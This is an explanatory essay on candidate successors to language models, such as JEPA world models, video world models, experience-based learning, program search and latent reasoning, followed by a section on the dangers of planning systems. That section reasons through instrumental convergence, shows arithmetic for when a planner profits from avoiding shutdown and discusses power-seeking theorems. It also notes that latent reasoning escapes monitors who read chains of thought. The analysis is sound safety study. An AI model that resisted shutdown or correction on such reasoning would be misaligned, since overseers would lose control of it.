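The result that sceptics cite most often comes from the same AAAI survey, in which 76% of those who answered said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. They could choose which topics to answer, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of a much smaller group than 475.

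The wording of the survey question is a bigger problem. AAAI published the results in March 2025, when reasoning models had been public for about six months. Someone who expected AGI to come from a transformer with better memory and more reinforcement learning could have answered "unlikely", because those additions go beyond scaling up. Genewein and colleagues likewise report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AI, but they classify the additions that most researchers are working on as evolutions of that recipe. The survey therefore shows that most respondents thought something was missing, but not that they thought a new paradigm was necessary.

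In the survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning estimated that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit statements by formal rules, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Language models have since solved major problems with a much smaller symbolic contribution than that estimate suggests, though Lean, which was essential to trusting the results, is a symbolic system.

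The people who answer such surveys also differ from those who build the largest models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that researchers who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies scaling them up. Company researchers also have a financial reason to be optimistic about these methods, but his explanation means that they could be sincere and still be an unrepresentative sample.

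The Forecasting Research Institute published a newer survey of experts on AI's effects in November 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. We can't tell from this forecast which paradigm the experts expected to produce such AI.

Leading figures disagree less about this than their public reputations suggest. Fortune (2026) described a clear contrast in views at the World Economic Forum in January over how close current models are to human intelligence. Amodei predicted there that AI would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. Hassabis has said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, but he puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age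 of scaling and says the field has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". LeCun expects the next breakthrough to come from world models. All of them except Amodei leave considerable room for a new idea, though Hassabis still estimates that human-level AI is only two or three years away.

### Will a new paradigm arrive first?

A new paradigm could replace deep learning before general AI arrives, even if deep learning would have been enough to reach it. LED bulbs replaced filament bulbs that already gave enough light, and a cheaper or faster design could replace language models in the same way. Even if a new paradigm is necessary, it could arrive soon, so showing that today's methods are insufficient doesn't show that general AI is far off.

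Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* puts numbers on this with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years has a probability of

t / (t + s)

of lasting at least another s years. The transformer has been the leading design for nine years. The chance that it lasts nine more is 9 / 18, or 50%, and the chance that it lasts three more is 9 / 12, or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

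These figures are a useful corrective to the assumption that a new paradigm must be decades away, but they are rough. Each rests on a general rule and one date, and an advance as important as the transformer might still not supply the missing ability. If there is an even chance that such an advance would supply it, the probability of getting the right advance within three years falls from 25% to 12.5%.

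A new design also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but the essay argues that most of those years went into scaling up, and that companies now have enough computing power to test a promising design at full size almost at once. That seems right for a design that can learn from existing data. It is less convincing for world models, which need recordings of physical activity that hardly anyone has collected.

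Language models have a large head start. Transformer's article suggests that they may reach some threshold of general intelligence before any alternative is ready, and even LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Companies also have little reason to take a risk on an unproven design while the current one keeps improving. But they are also preparing in case it stops improving, and OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

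Language models could also help to invent their own successor. Sarma and colleagues describe the sceptical view that they can't, because a new paradigm takes a creative leap that only people can reliably make. The mathematical results of 2026 count against this view, but a new architecture is harder to check than a proof. To learn whether a new kind of network still works at a thousand times the size, somebody has to train it at that size. Small improvements to existing networks are much cheaper to test, so language models may speed up progress within the current paradigm well before they help to replace it.

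## Designs proposed to follow today's language models

Nearly all the proposed successors to language models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. They usually differ from language models in what they predict or where their training signal comes from.

| Design | Ability it is meant to supply | Keeps neural networks and gradient training? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint embedding world models | Predicting the results of physical actions | Yes |
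| Video-generating world models | The same, and places for agents to practise | Yes |
| Learning from experience | Knowledge that no human text contains | Yes |
| Neurosymbolic systems | Exact rules from a few examples | In part |
| Continual learning | Keeping what a model learns after release | Yes |
| Reasoning in internal activity | Long reasoning without writing out each step | Yes |

### LeCun's plan for an agent

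*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes the best-known alternative, a design for machines that learn mostly by watching. Trial and error in the real world is slow and dangerous. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly, while a person can predict this from a general sense of how objects move.

Yann LeCun's proposed agent has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A world model predicts the states each sequence would lead to, and a cost module gives worse states higher scores. A short-term memory stores states and their scores, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. The agent carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest score, then re-estimates the state of the world and replans.

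Part of the cost is a fixed penalty that engineers build in for things like damage to the robot. A trainable critic learns to predict how much of that penalty lies ahead. Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the final cost and use gradient descent to improve its plan. MuZero, by contrast, has to try moves one at a time.

LeCun wrote that almost all of these ideas came from other people and that his contribution was to assemble them. Much of that work remains to be done. Meta AI's preview of the plan, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), listed how to train the critic and the configurator as open problems. Experiments since then have mostly tested one module, the world model.

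### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the next video frame rather than every pixel. A driver needs to predict what nearby cars will do, but not how each leaf beside the road will move. A network that predicts every pixel has to model the leaves too, while JEPA's summary can leave them out. An encoder turns the current frame into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses this list and an action to predict the list for the next frame. Training compares this prediction with the encoder's list for the actual next frame.

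*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the training loss for one version, which in simplified notation is the average of

‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

where o is the current observation, a is the action and o′ is the next observation. E is the encoder and P the predictor. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one.

Without the second term, the encoder could turn every frame into (0, 0). The predictor would then always be right by outputting (0, 0), but the lists would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. The penalty R(E) prevents it, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

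Designers can prevent collapse in several ways. One early method, VICReg, requires each number in the list to vary by at least a set amount across examples, and pushes the numbers to be independent of each other. A newer penalty, SIGReg, pushes the lists toward a bell-shaped distribution. V-JEPA 2, Meta's large video model, takes its target lists from a second encoder instead of using such a penalty. The loss does not adjust the second encoder's weights directly; they are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights.

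LeCun's plan also included a variable for whatever cannot be predicted from the current frame. If a car is approaching a junction, changing this variable should switch the prediction between the car stopping and the car driving on. The largest JEPA predictors so far omit the variable and make a single prediction, so they do not yet address how to represent uncertainty, which the 2022 paper treated as one of two essential questions.

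### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict summaries of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which included the arm's movements but no labels for the task or whether the arm succeeded at it.

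A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the finished result. The planner encodes the photograph and searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that encoding, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences. If the photograph is encoded as (4, 1), an action that leads to (3, 1) is at distance 1 and one that leads to (1, 2) is at distance 4. The planner draws 800 random candidates, keeps the closest, draws new ones around those, and repeats this ten times.

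The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, after further training Octo on the full set of robot recordings.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
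| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, and this is the best evidence for LeCun's view that watching can replace most practice. The figures are rough, since each lab ran only ten trials per task. People also helped the system more than the table shows. For picking and placing, they supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the program switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. In the timed tests, the planner looked only one action ahead, and an action could move the hand by at most 13 centimetres. People therefore did most of the long-range planning. They also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

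### A second level of planning

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the same kind of planner never succeeded at picking and placing when it was given only a picture of the final result, without the extra photographs. If the hand starts near the destination and the cup is elsewhere, a planner that always reduces the difference between the scene and the goal won't move the hand away to get the cup, because that first makes the scene look less like the goal.

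The remedy was a second world model that predicts over longer stretches of time, up to about four seconds in training. It works with macro-actions, short codes that each stand for a series of small movements. The upper planner finds a sequence of macro-actions leading to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the lower planner's target. With this addition, the robot succeeded with the cup in 70% of 50 trials and with the box in 60%. A leading imitation-based model, π0.5, succeeded in 68% with the cup and 36% with the box, when given written instructions and trained on about 77 times as much data.

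This is an advance in planning because the system now finds the intermediate goals itself. In 2025, people had to supply photographs of them. LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), has extended the idea with H-JEPA, which uses three levels and raised success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). The H-JEPA paper's five authors all list AMI Labs as their affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by the company's staff came from their previous employers.

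### Does it improve with scale?

Language models became dominant partly because developers could predict how much a larger one would improve. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, looked for the same regularity in world models. Working with Meta, they trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error followed

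error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the amount of computing and E is the error that would remain however much computing they used. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models closely.

Simpler abilities also appeared with less computing. Models needed little to learn to move the hand to a given position, more to move while holding an object, still more to get around an obstacle, and about 10²² operations before any could push an object toward a target. On the real robot, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were carrying.

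| Task on the real robot | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67% | 5% |
| Lift | 50% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 53% |

The comparison is loose because RoboJEPA received a photograph of the goal and π0.5 received a written instruction. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data, which mostly shows picking and placing. If so, the results illustrate an advantage of planning over imitation, which depends on somebody having demonstrated the task. A planner can attempt any task if it has a photograph of the goal.

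Two findings are less encouraging for the design. The best-fitting curves suggest that the models are already close to the lowest error that more computing can reach, at least with the current data and training method. Training them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered that minimum, so better training can still help. RoboJEPA's 27% success rate at picking and placing is also far below the 70% and 60% of the two-level planner, whose models learned from about 130 hours of recordings. These were separate tests, but they suggest that a second level of planning matters more for this task than size.

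A compact successor, *La-JEPA* (2026), roughly matches π0.5 on average across four tabletop tasks without pretraining its action network on robot data. It did learn from demonstrations of those four tasks, though, and π0.5 was still better at the longest, which involved setting out plates, a spoon and a fork.

### Whether the summary captures the world

A low prediction error doesn't guarantee that the encoder captures the facts that matter, such as an object's position and speed. A May 2026 paper described in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) proves that one version of JEPA does capture them under certain conditions. The encoder's lists then match the true variables, apart from a rotation, and planning with the lists gives the same actions as planning with the variables.

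One condition is that the training data cover the possible states roughly evenly. The researchers checked this with a simulated two-jointed arm. When the arm's positions covered the whole range, the network's lists accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the lists never accounted for more than half.

This resembles the contrast between the language model that learned Othello from varied games and the one that learned New York from ordinary taxi routes. It is also a practical problem for world models, because most recordings of robots and people show them pursuing a goal. Switching from a language model to a JEPA doesn't remove the need for varied data.

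Another limit is in answering questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose a boat steers north for ten kilometres and an unknown current carries it three kilometres east of its course. A model that has learned only from what did happen can predict where a boat steering east would typically end up, but not where this boat would have ended up in the same current. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku proved in November that no amount of such data is enough to answer these questions.

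Their solution uses the outcome the model did observe. In the simplest case, the model compares its prediction with the boat's real position, attributes the three-kilometre gap to the current, and adds three kilometres to its prediction for a journey east. In four physics simulators, estimates of this general kind accounted for 86–96% of the variation in the true answers, up from 38–46%, with no further training. An agent that can do this can tell a bad decision from bad luck, which matters a lot for learning from its mistakes.

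### What AMI Labs has shown so far

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, Observer reports. The funding shows investors' interest in LeCun's ideas but is little evidence that they work. In June, LeCun said he hoped for "a complete change of the blueprints of intelligent systems" but said it would not happen within a year.

By mid-November AMI Labs had announced no product, model or benchmark result, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. AMI Labs' leaders did not expect to have anything to sell for about five years. FutureSearch gave AMI Labs a 15% chance of beating the leading language-model systems on a widely recognised test before 2028, partly because those systems are improving at physical tasks too. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics benchmark. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes world models and language models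 as complementary, a more modest position than LeCun's.

None of the JEPA experiments above compares a world model with a leading language model. A meaningful comparison would test both on a job that neither has practised, such as clearing an unfamiliar kitchen. If a JEPA robot learned the job from an hour or two of video and practice, and a robot run by a language model needed far more, that would be good evidence for LeCun's design.

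### World models that generate video

Other developers want their models to produce pictures. *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026) traces many of these projects to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Ha describes the aim as letting an agent practise inside "hallucinated dreams" before it acts in the real world.

Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a photorealistic place that an agent can move through. The news site Transformer reports that the places last only a few minutes and allow little beyond walking and jumping. It also quotes World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, as saying that both Genie 3 and World Labs' own earlier model show "what a viewer would see, not what is." A city that looks perfect from above can become incoherent when someone drives through it. World Labs has since released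 Atlas, a model that can reconstruct places as well as generate them, according to its *Research & Insights* page.

Planning with video also takes a lot of computing. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to control the same robot arm. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos reached the right position in 80% of trials but never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. The difference in speed is better established than the difference in skill, because Cosmos considered fewer candidates and Nvidia had not designed it for this task. Even without planning, Odyssey's video model needs an Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost $40,000, for each person using it.

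One clear advantage of generated video is that a person or an ordinary program can look at it. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) identifies the lack of readable output as the main drawback of the JEPA approach. A model can also combine the two approaches. PAN 2, an open model from Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal state and then reconstructs the video from it, so that users can check the prediction against what really happens (WAM, *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026). Zholus and colleagues likewise trained a separate network to turn RoboJEPA's lists back into pictures, but only for people to look at.

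The test of a video model is whether skills a robot practices inside it work in the real world. If a robot trained only in generated kitchens could cook in real ones, its developers would have solved the shortage of physical data that holds back every AI design for controlling robots.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", that AI is running out of things to learn from people and will have to try things itself to make discoveries. They expect future agents to learn continuously over months or years, whereas today's models start each conversation afresh. Such agents would use sensors and machines as well as text. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's resting heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of whether an answer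 looks good.

Language models already learn by reinforcement, but only after pretraining on human text has given them most of what they know. Silver now favours a design in which that knowledge would come from experience instead.

In April 2026 he raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build such a system without imitating any human data. Transformer reports that the company has no product and probably won't for some time. The main evidence for its approach is still AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

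Chess is unusually well suited to learning from scratch, because even two players who move at random eventually finish a game and get a result to learn from. Most useful work doesn't provide such feedback to random attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a system that picks tokens at random has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would practically never earn a reward to learn from. Pretraining solves this problem by making sensible attempts likely from the start. A system without pretraining would need another source of early success, such as tasks that start simple and get harder, or a reward for finding something new.

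The essay's argument about discovery is also weaker than it was in 2025. Since then, language models first trained on human text have found proofs that no human had found, with help from reinforcement learning and checkers. A hybrid that starts from human data and then learns mostly from its own results seems more likely to succeed than a system that starts without human data. Ineffable Intelligence could prove this wrong by building one system that learns several unrelated kinds of work from experience alone and does them better than a pretrained model given the same amount of computing power.

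### Searching for programs

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, such as rules or computer code, because the two fail in different ways. A neural network can handle messy input but may learn a shortcut. A program applies its rule exactly, but a person or a machine has to find that rule first.

One way to find a program that solves a task is to search for it. Suppose a solver for ARC's grid puzzles has 50 building blocks, such as "find the largest shape" or "move down". There are 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, ways to put six of them in a row. The solver therefore needs guidance about which programs to try, and a rule for choosing among those that fit the puzzle's examples.

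A common rule is to prefer the shortest description of the examples, measured in bits, counting both the program and any corrections to its output. In the invented puzzle, the largest shape is kept and drops to the bottom, and each of the two example answers is a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The lengths of the two short programs here are made up, and the other figures follow from the size of the grids.

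| Explanation of the two answers | Program | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest shape and drop it | 40 bits | 0 | 40 bits |
| Keep the blue shape and drop it | 35 bits | 80 bits | 115 bits |
| Store both answers square by square | 664 bits | 0 | 664 bits |

The short correct program is the best choice. The second program gets eight squares of one answer wrong, and each correction takes about 10 bits to give a position and a colour. Storing the answers fits perfectly but is long and would not help with a new grid.

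*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which works on this principle and was built to see how far a system could get without any neural network. AlexNot evolves a population of programs by changing them and keeping the better ones, and hand-written pattern detectors suggest where to look. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle.

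That is very cheap for a test on which GPT-style systems struggled in 2025. A person can also read every program AlexNot writes. The neural system that won the 2025 competition scored 24.03%, and AlexNot combined with that system scored 31.53% on the 2026 leaderboard. The two scores come from different contests, but they fit Case and Danger's view that the combination beats either part.

The gain looks small compared with what networks achieved that year, when the winning entry reached 91.25%. AlexNot also depends on people choosing detectors that suit grid puzzles. A second version rediscovered known differential equations from a few noisy measurements, so the approach can work beyond grids, but it has produced no comparable results in fields where nobody can list the building blocks. Case and Danger don't want AI to go back to using symbols alone.

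Language models may incorporate the neurosymbolic design before it can replace them. GPT-6 Astra wrote small programs to model ARC's games, and Claude used Lean to check its proofs, so both already worked as neurosymbolic systems in a broad sense. To overtake them, a separate design would have to learn exact rules in an open-ended subject where a language model with a code editor, given the same data, could only guess at them.

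### Learning after release

Continual learning keeps the basic design of today's models but lets a model's weights change while people use it. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on new material, including weights that older skills depend on, so the model can lose those skills.

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. It works, but the developer must store the old data and keep paying to train on them. Another remedy is to freeze the main network and train a small set of added weights for each customer or subject. This protects the old skills, but what the model learns in one set doesn't automatically improve another.

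DeepMind researchers proposed a third method in 2017, elastic weight consolidation, which makes important weights harder to move. While the model learns a new task, training minimises

new loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, θᵢ is its value now, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. Suppose that λ is 2 and that two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1. Moving the first by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the loss, and moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.025. Training will mostly change the second. After enough new tasks, though, few unimportant weights remain, so the model either stops learning or starts to forget.

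The main alternative is for the model to keep written notes, which a person can read and correct. A convincing result would be a model that got steadily better at one office's work over six months, outperformed an identical model that only kept notes, and scored no worse on its old tests.

### Reasoning without words

When a language model writes a chain of thought, it reduces its internal activity to one token at each step. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the activity in the last layer is a list of thousands of numbers. Coconut, a design that researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego introduced in 2024, feeds that list back in as the next input instead of a token. It repeats this for several steps before returning to writing words.

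In principle, this lets a model keep several possibilities open. At a fork in a maze, a list of numbers can give some weight to both directions, whereas writing "turn left" commits to one. The researchers trained a small model to do this by starting with written solutions and replacing the steps with internal ones, a few at a time. It then did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that require searching many paths, but worse on school mathematics.

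Later designs repeat computation inside the network. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token, and can use more repetitions for harder problems. This removes the fixed limit on the number of dependent steps in one pass.

Both designs keep neural networks and gradient training, and Huginn is still a transformer. But their internal steps have to run one after another, whereas a transformer in pretraining can process every token of a text at once because the text already exists. These steps are also unreadable, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

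The time horizon without a chain of thought, which is about three minutes for GPT-5.5, is an existing measure that can be used to test looped models. If a looped model could do hours of work without writing out its reasoning, at a similar cost, that would show that written reasoning had been a workaround.

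## Benefits and dangers of a system that plans

A classifier can label a chest scan "pneumonia" or "normal", but it can't ask whether the patient has travelled recently or order a blood test when the scan is unclear. A doctor has to decide what to find out next, which is much of the work of diagnosis in a difficult case.

### A system that orders its own tests

Microsoft built MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) to work through a diagnosis step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth vetoes expensive tests that would add little,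 and the fifth checks that the requests are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

Choosing a test is planning on a small scale, because the system has to predict how each possible result would change its diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having illness A and a 40% chance of having illness B. If a test is positive in 90% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B, a positive result raises the probability of A to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. A test that is positive in 80% of patients with either illness leaves the probability at 60% whatever the result, so ordering it would waste money.

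To evaluate the system, the researchers turned published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the request was off track. Another model judges the final diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

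The journal *Science* published the main results for MAI-DxO in October 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On 325 cases from an emergency department, it scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%.

The comparison somewhat favors the system. Microsoft did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The emergency cases covered only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. When clinicians reviewed 71 of these records, they corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, so the diagnoses used as correct answers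 included errors. The study also measured whether the diagnosis was right, not whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Most of the skill comes from the language model. GPT-5 without the five doctors got 78.9% of the difficult cases right at an estimated $8,400 per case, according to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026). MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and cut the cost per case by about $3,000, but made almost no difference on the emergency cases. It helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. Tests on planning puzzles showed the same pattern.

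### One ability for defence and attack

Longer searches can find things experts have missed, and some of those discoveries are dangerous if misused. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers had entered it in a US government competition for signatures that would withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

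Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the project. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to exploit it.

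For HAWK's smallest keys, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but they would have to double in size to provide the intended security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

HAWK's team withdrew it from the competition. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, considers this a success for the review process, which is fair because nobody was using HAWK yet. But whether the ability to find such flaws protects people or harms them depends on who uses it and when. If the flaw had gone unnoticed until banks and browsers depended on HAWK's smallest keys, and a criminal had run the same search first, the same 60 hours of work would have produced a way to forge signatures.

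Classifiers can also be used for good or harm. A program that recognises faces can find a missing child or a dissident. But its categories limit what anyone can do with it, while a planning system that can search one design for flaws can do the same with many others.

### How a classifier fails and how a planner fails

The danger in the HAWK example comes from the person giving the instructions. A planner can also cause harm that nobody intends, and it does so differently from a classifier.

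A classifier causes harm when a person or another program acts on a wrong label. Sometimes an attacker causes the error with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to change the label. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change. A classifier that had labelled the original "panda" with 58% confidence labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

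Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. The programs mislabelled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Distribution shift also causes errors, as with the tumour detectors that did no better than chance at an unfamiliar hospital.

All of these failures are false labels, and a more accurate classifier makes fewer of them, but a planner can do harm even when all its predictions are correct. Suppose a hospital asks a planner to reduce the average wait for surgery. It correctly predicts that the easiest way is to take patients who need long operations off the list, a solution that a worse planner might never have found. The average wait falls, and those patients go untreated.

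| | Classifier | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | A false label | A goal that differs from what people intended |
| Who turns it into harm | Whoever acts on the label | The system itself, through its actions |
| Effect of greater skill | Fewer false labels | More effective pursuit of the wrong goal |
| Effect of people noticing | They correct the label or retrain the classifier | They do the same, unless the system's plan prevents it |

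The distinction between classifiers and planners is less clear in real systems. If a car brakes whenever its classifier outputs "pedestrian", nobody has time to check the label. Planners also make ordinary mistakes, as GPT-6 Astra did in its faulty experiment for Epoch. But the last row of the table has no equivalent for a classifier, because a classifier cannot compare a future in which people retrain it with one in which they don't.

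### From a wrong goal to resisting correction

The argument that capable planners could become dangerous on a large scale has four premises:

1. The system's goal differs from what people intended, because they specified it badly or because the system learned the wrong thing.
2. Many different goals share the same instrumental subgoals, which are things that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on or acquiring money.
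3. A capable planner finds these subgoals.
4. People fail to correct the system in time.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, unless its designers took precautions, a robot whose only goal is to play good chess would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while off. It would also try to acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Like Omohundro's argument, it doesn't require the machine to feel fear or hatred. It holds that machines with many different goals would probably share some subgoals, including self-preservation, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

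Some arithmetic shows why shutdown would matter to such a system. Suppose a planner has a task worth 10, and there is a 10% chance that people will shut it down before it finishes. The expected value of carrying on as normal is 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the planner can eliminate the risk of shutdown at a cost of 0.2, the expected value rises to 10 − 0.2, or 9.8. A system that picks the plan with the highest expected value will therefore avoid shutdown. In general, avoiding it pays whenever

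(probability of shutdown) × (value of the task) > cost of avoiding it

With these numbers, it pays as soon as the chance of shutdown exceeds 2%.

The calculation assumes that the goal gives zero value to every future in which people shut the system down, and no weight to people's wishes about shutdown. If another system would finish the task equally well, carrying on as normal would be worth the full 10, and resisting would only reduce that by 0.2. If the designers add a penalty of 1 for resisting, resistance is worth 8.8, less than the 9 from carrying on as normal, so the planner accepts the risk of shutdown. But a fixed penalty stops working when the stakes are high enough. For a task worth 1,000, removing a 10% chance of shutdown is worth 100, far more than the penalty.

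Skill at planning is not enough for the argument. The planner's world model must also include the planner itself, the people in charge of it and their ability to shut it down, and the planner must have some way to stop them. AlphaZero plans at chess far better than any person, but its world model contains only the board and its only actions are legal moves, so none of the plans it compares can involve the computer's off switch. Omohundro's robot would need a world model that covers much more than chess.

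### How many goals favour staying on?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a formal version of instrumental convergence. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. An agent has more power when it can choose among more outcomes. Suppose that each final outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent with only one outcome available gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose the better of two outcomes, it gets 2/3, and if it can choose the best of three, it gets 3/4.

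The theorem rests on counting the ways rewards can be assigned to outcomes. Suppose shutdown leads to one permanent outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by staying on. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, staying on is best in 99% of the assignments.

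Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the game's rules but replace its score with another reward, it is still best to avoid being killed by a ghost straight away under most possible rewards, because death leaves only one outcome while survival leaves thousands.

The proof covers agents that behave optimally in a finite, fully observable world, and no real system meets those conditions. It also counts every assignment of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Designers who give shutdown the highest reward have picked one of the six exceptions, and the theorem doesn't cover how hard that is to do.

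Keeping options open also falls far short of taking control from people. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges and fail to establish the kind of instrumental convergence that an argument for catastrophe needs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but concludes that it may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown, unless the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This exception makes sense because control over nearly everything would help with almost any goal, while an agent's goal determines which modest kinds of power are worth the effort.

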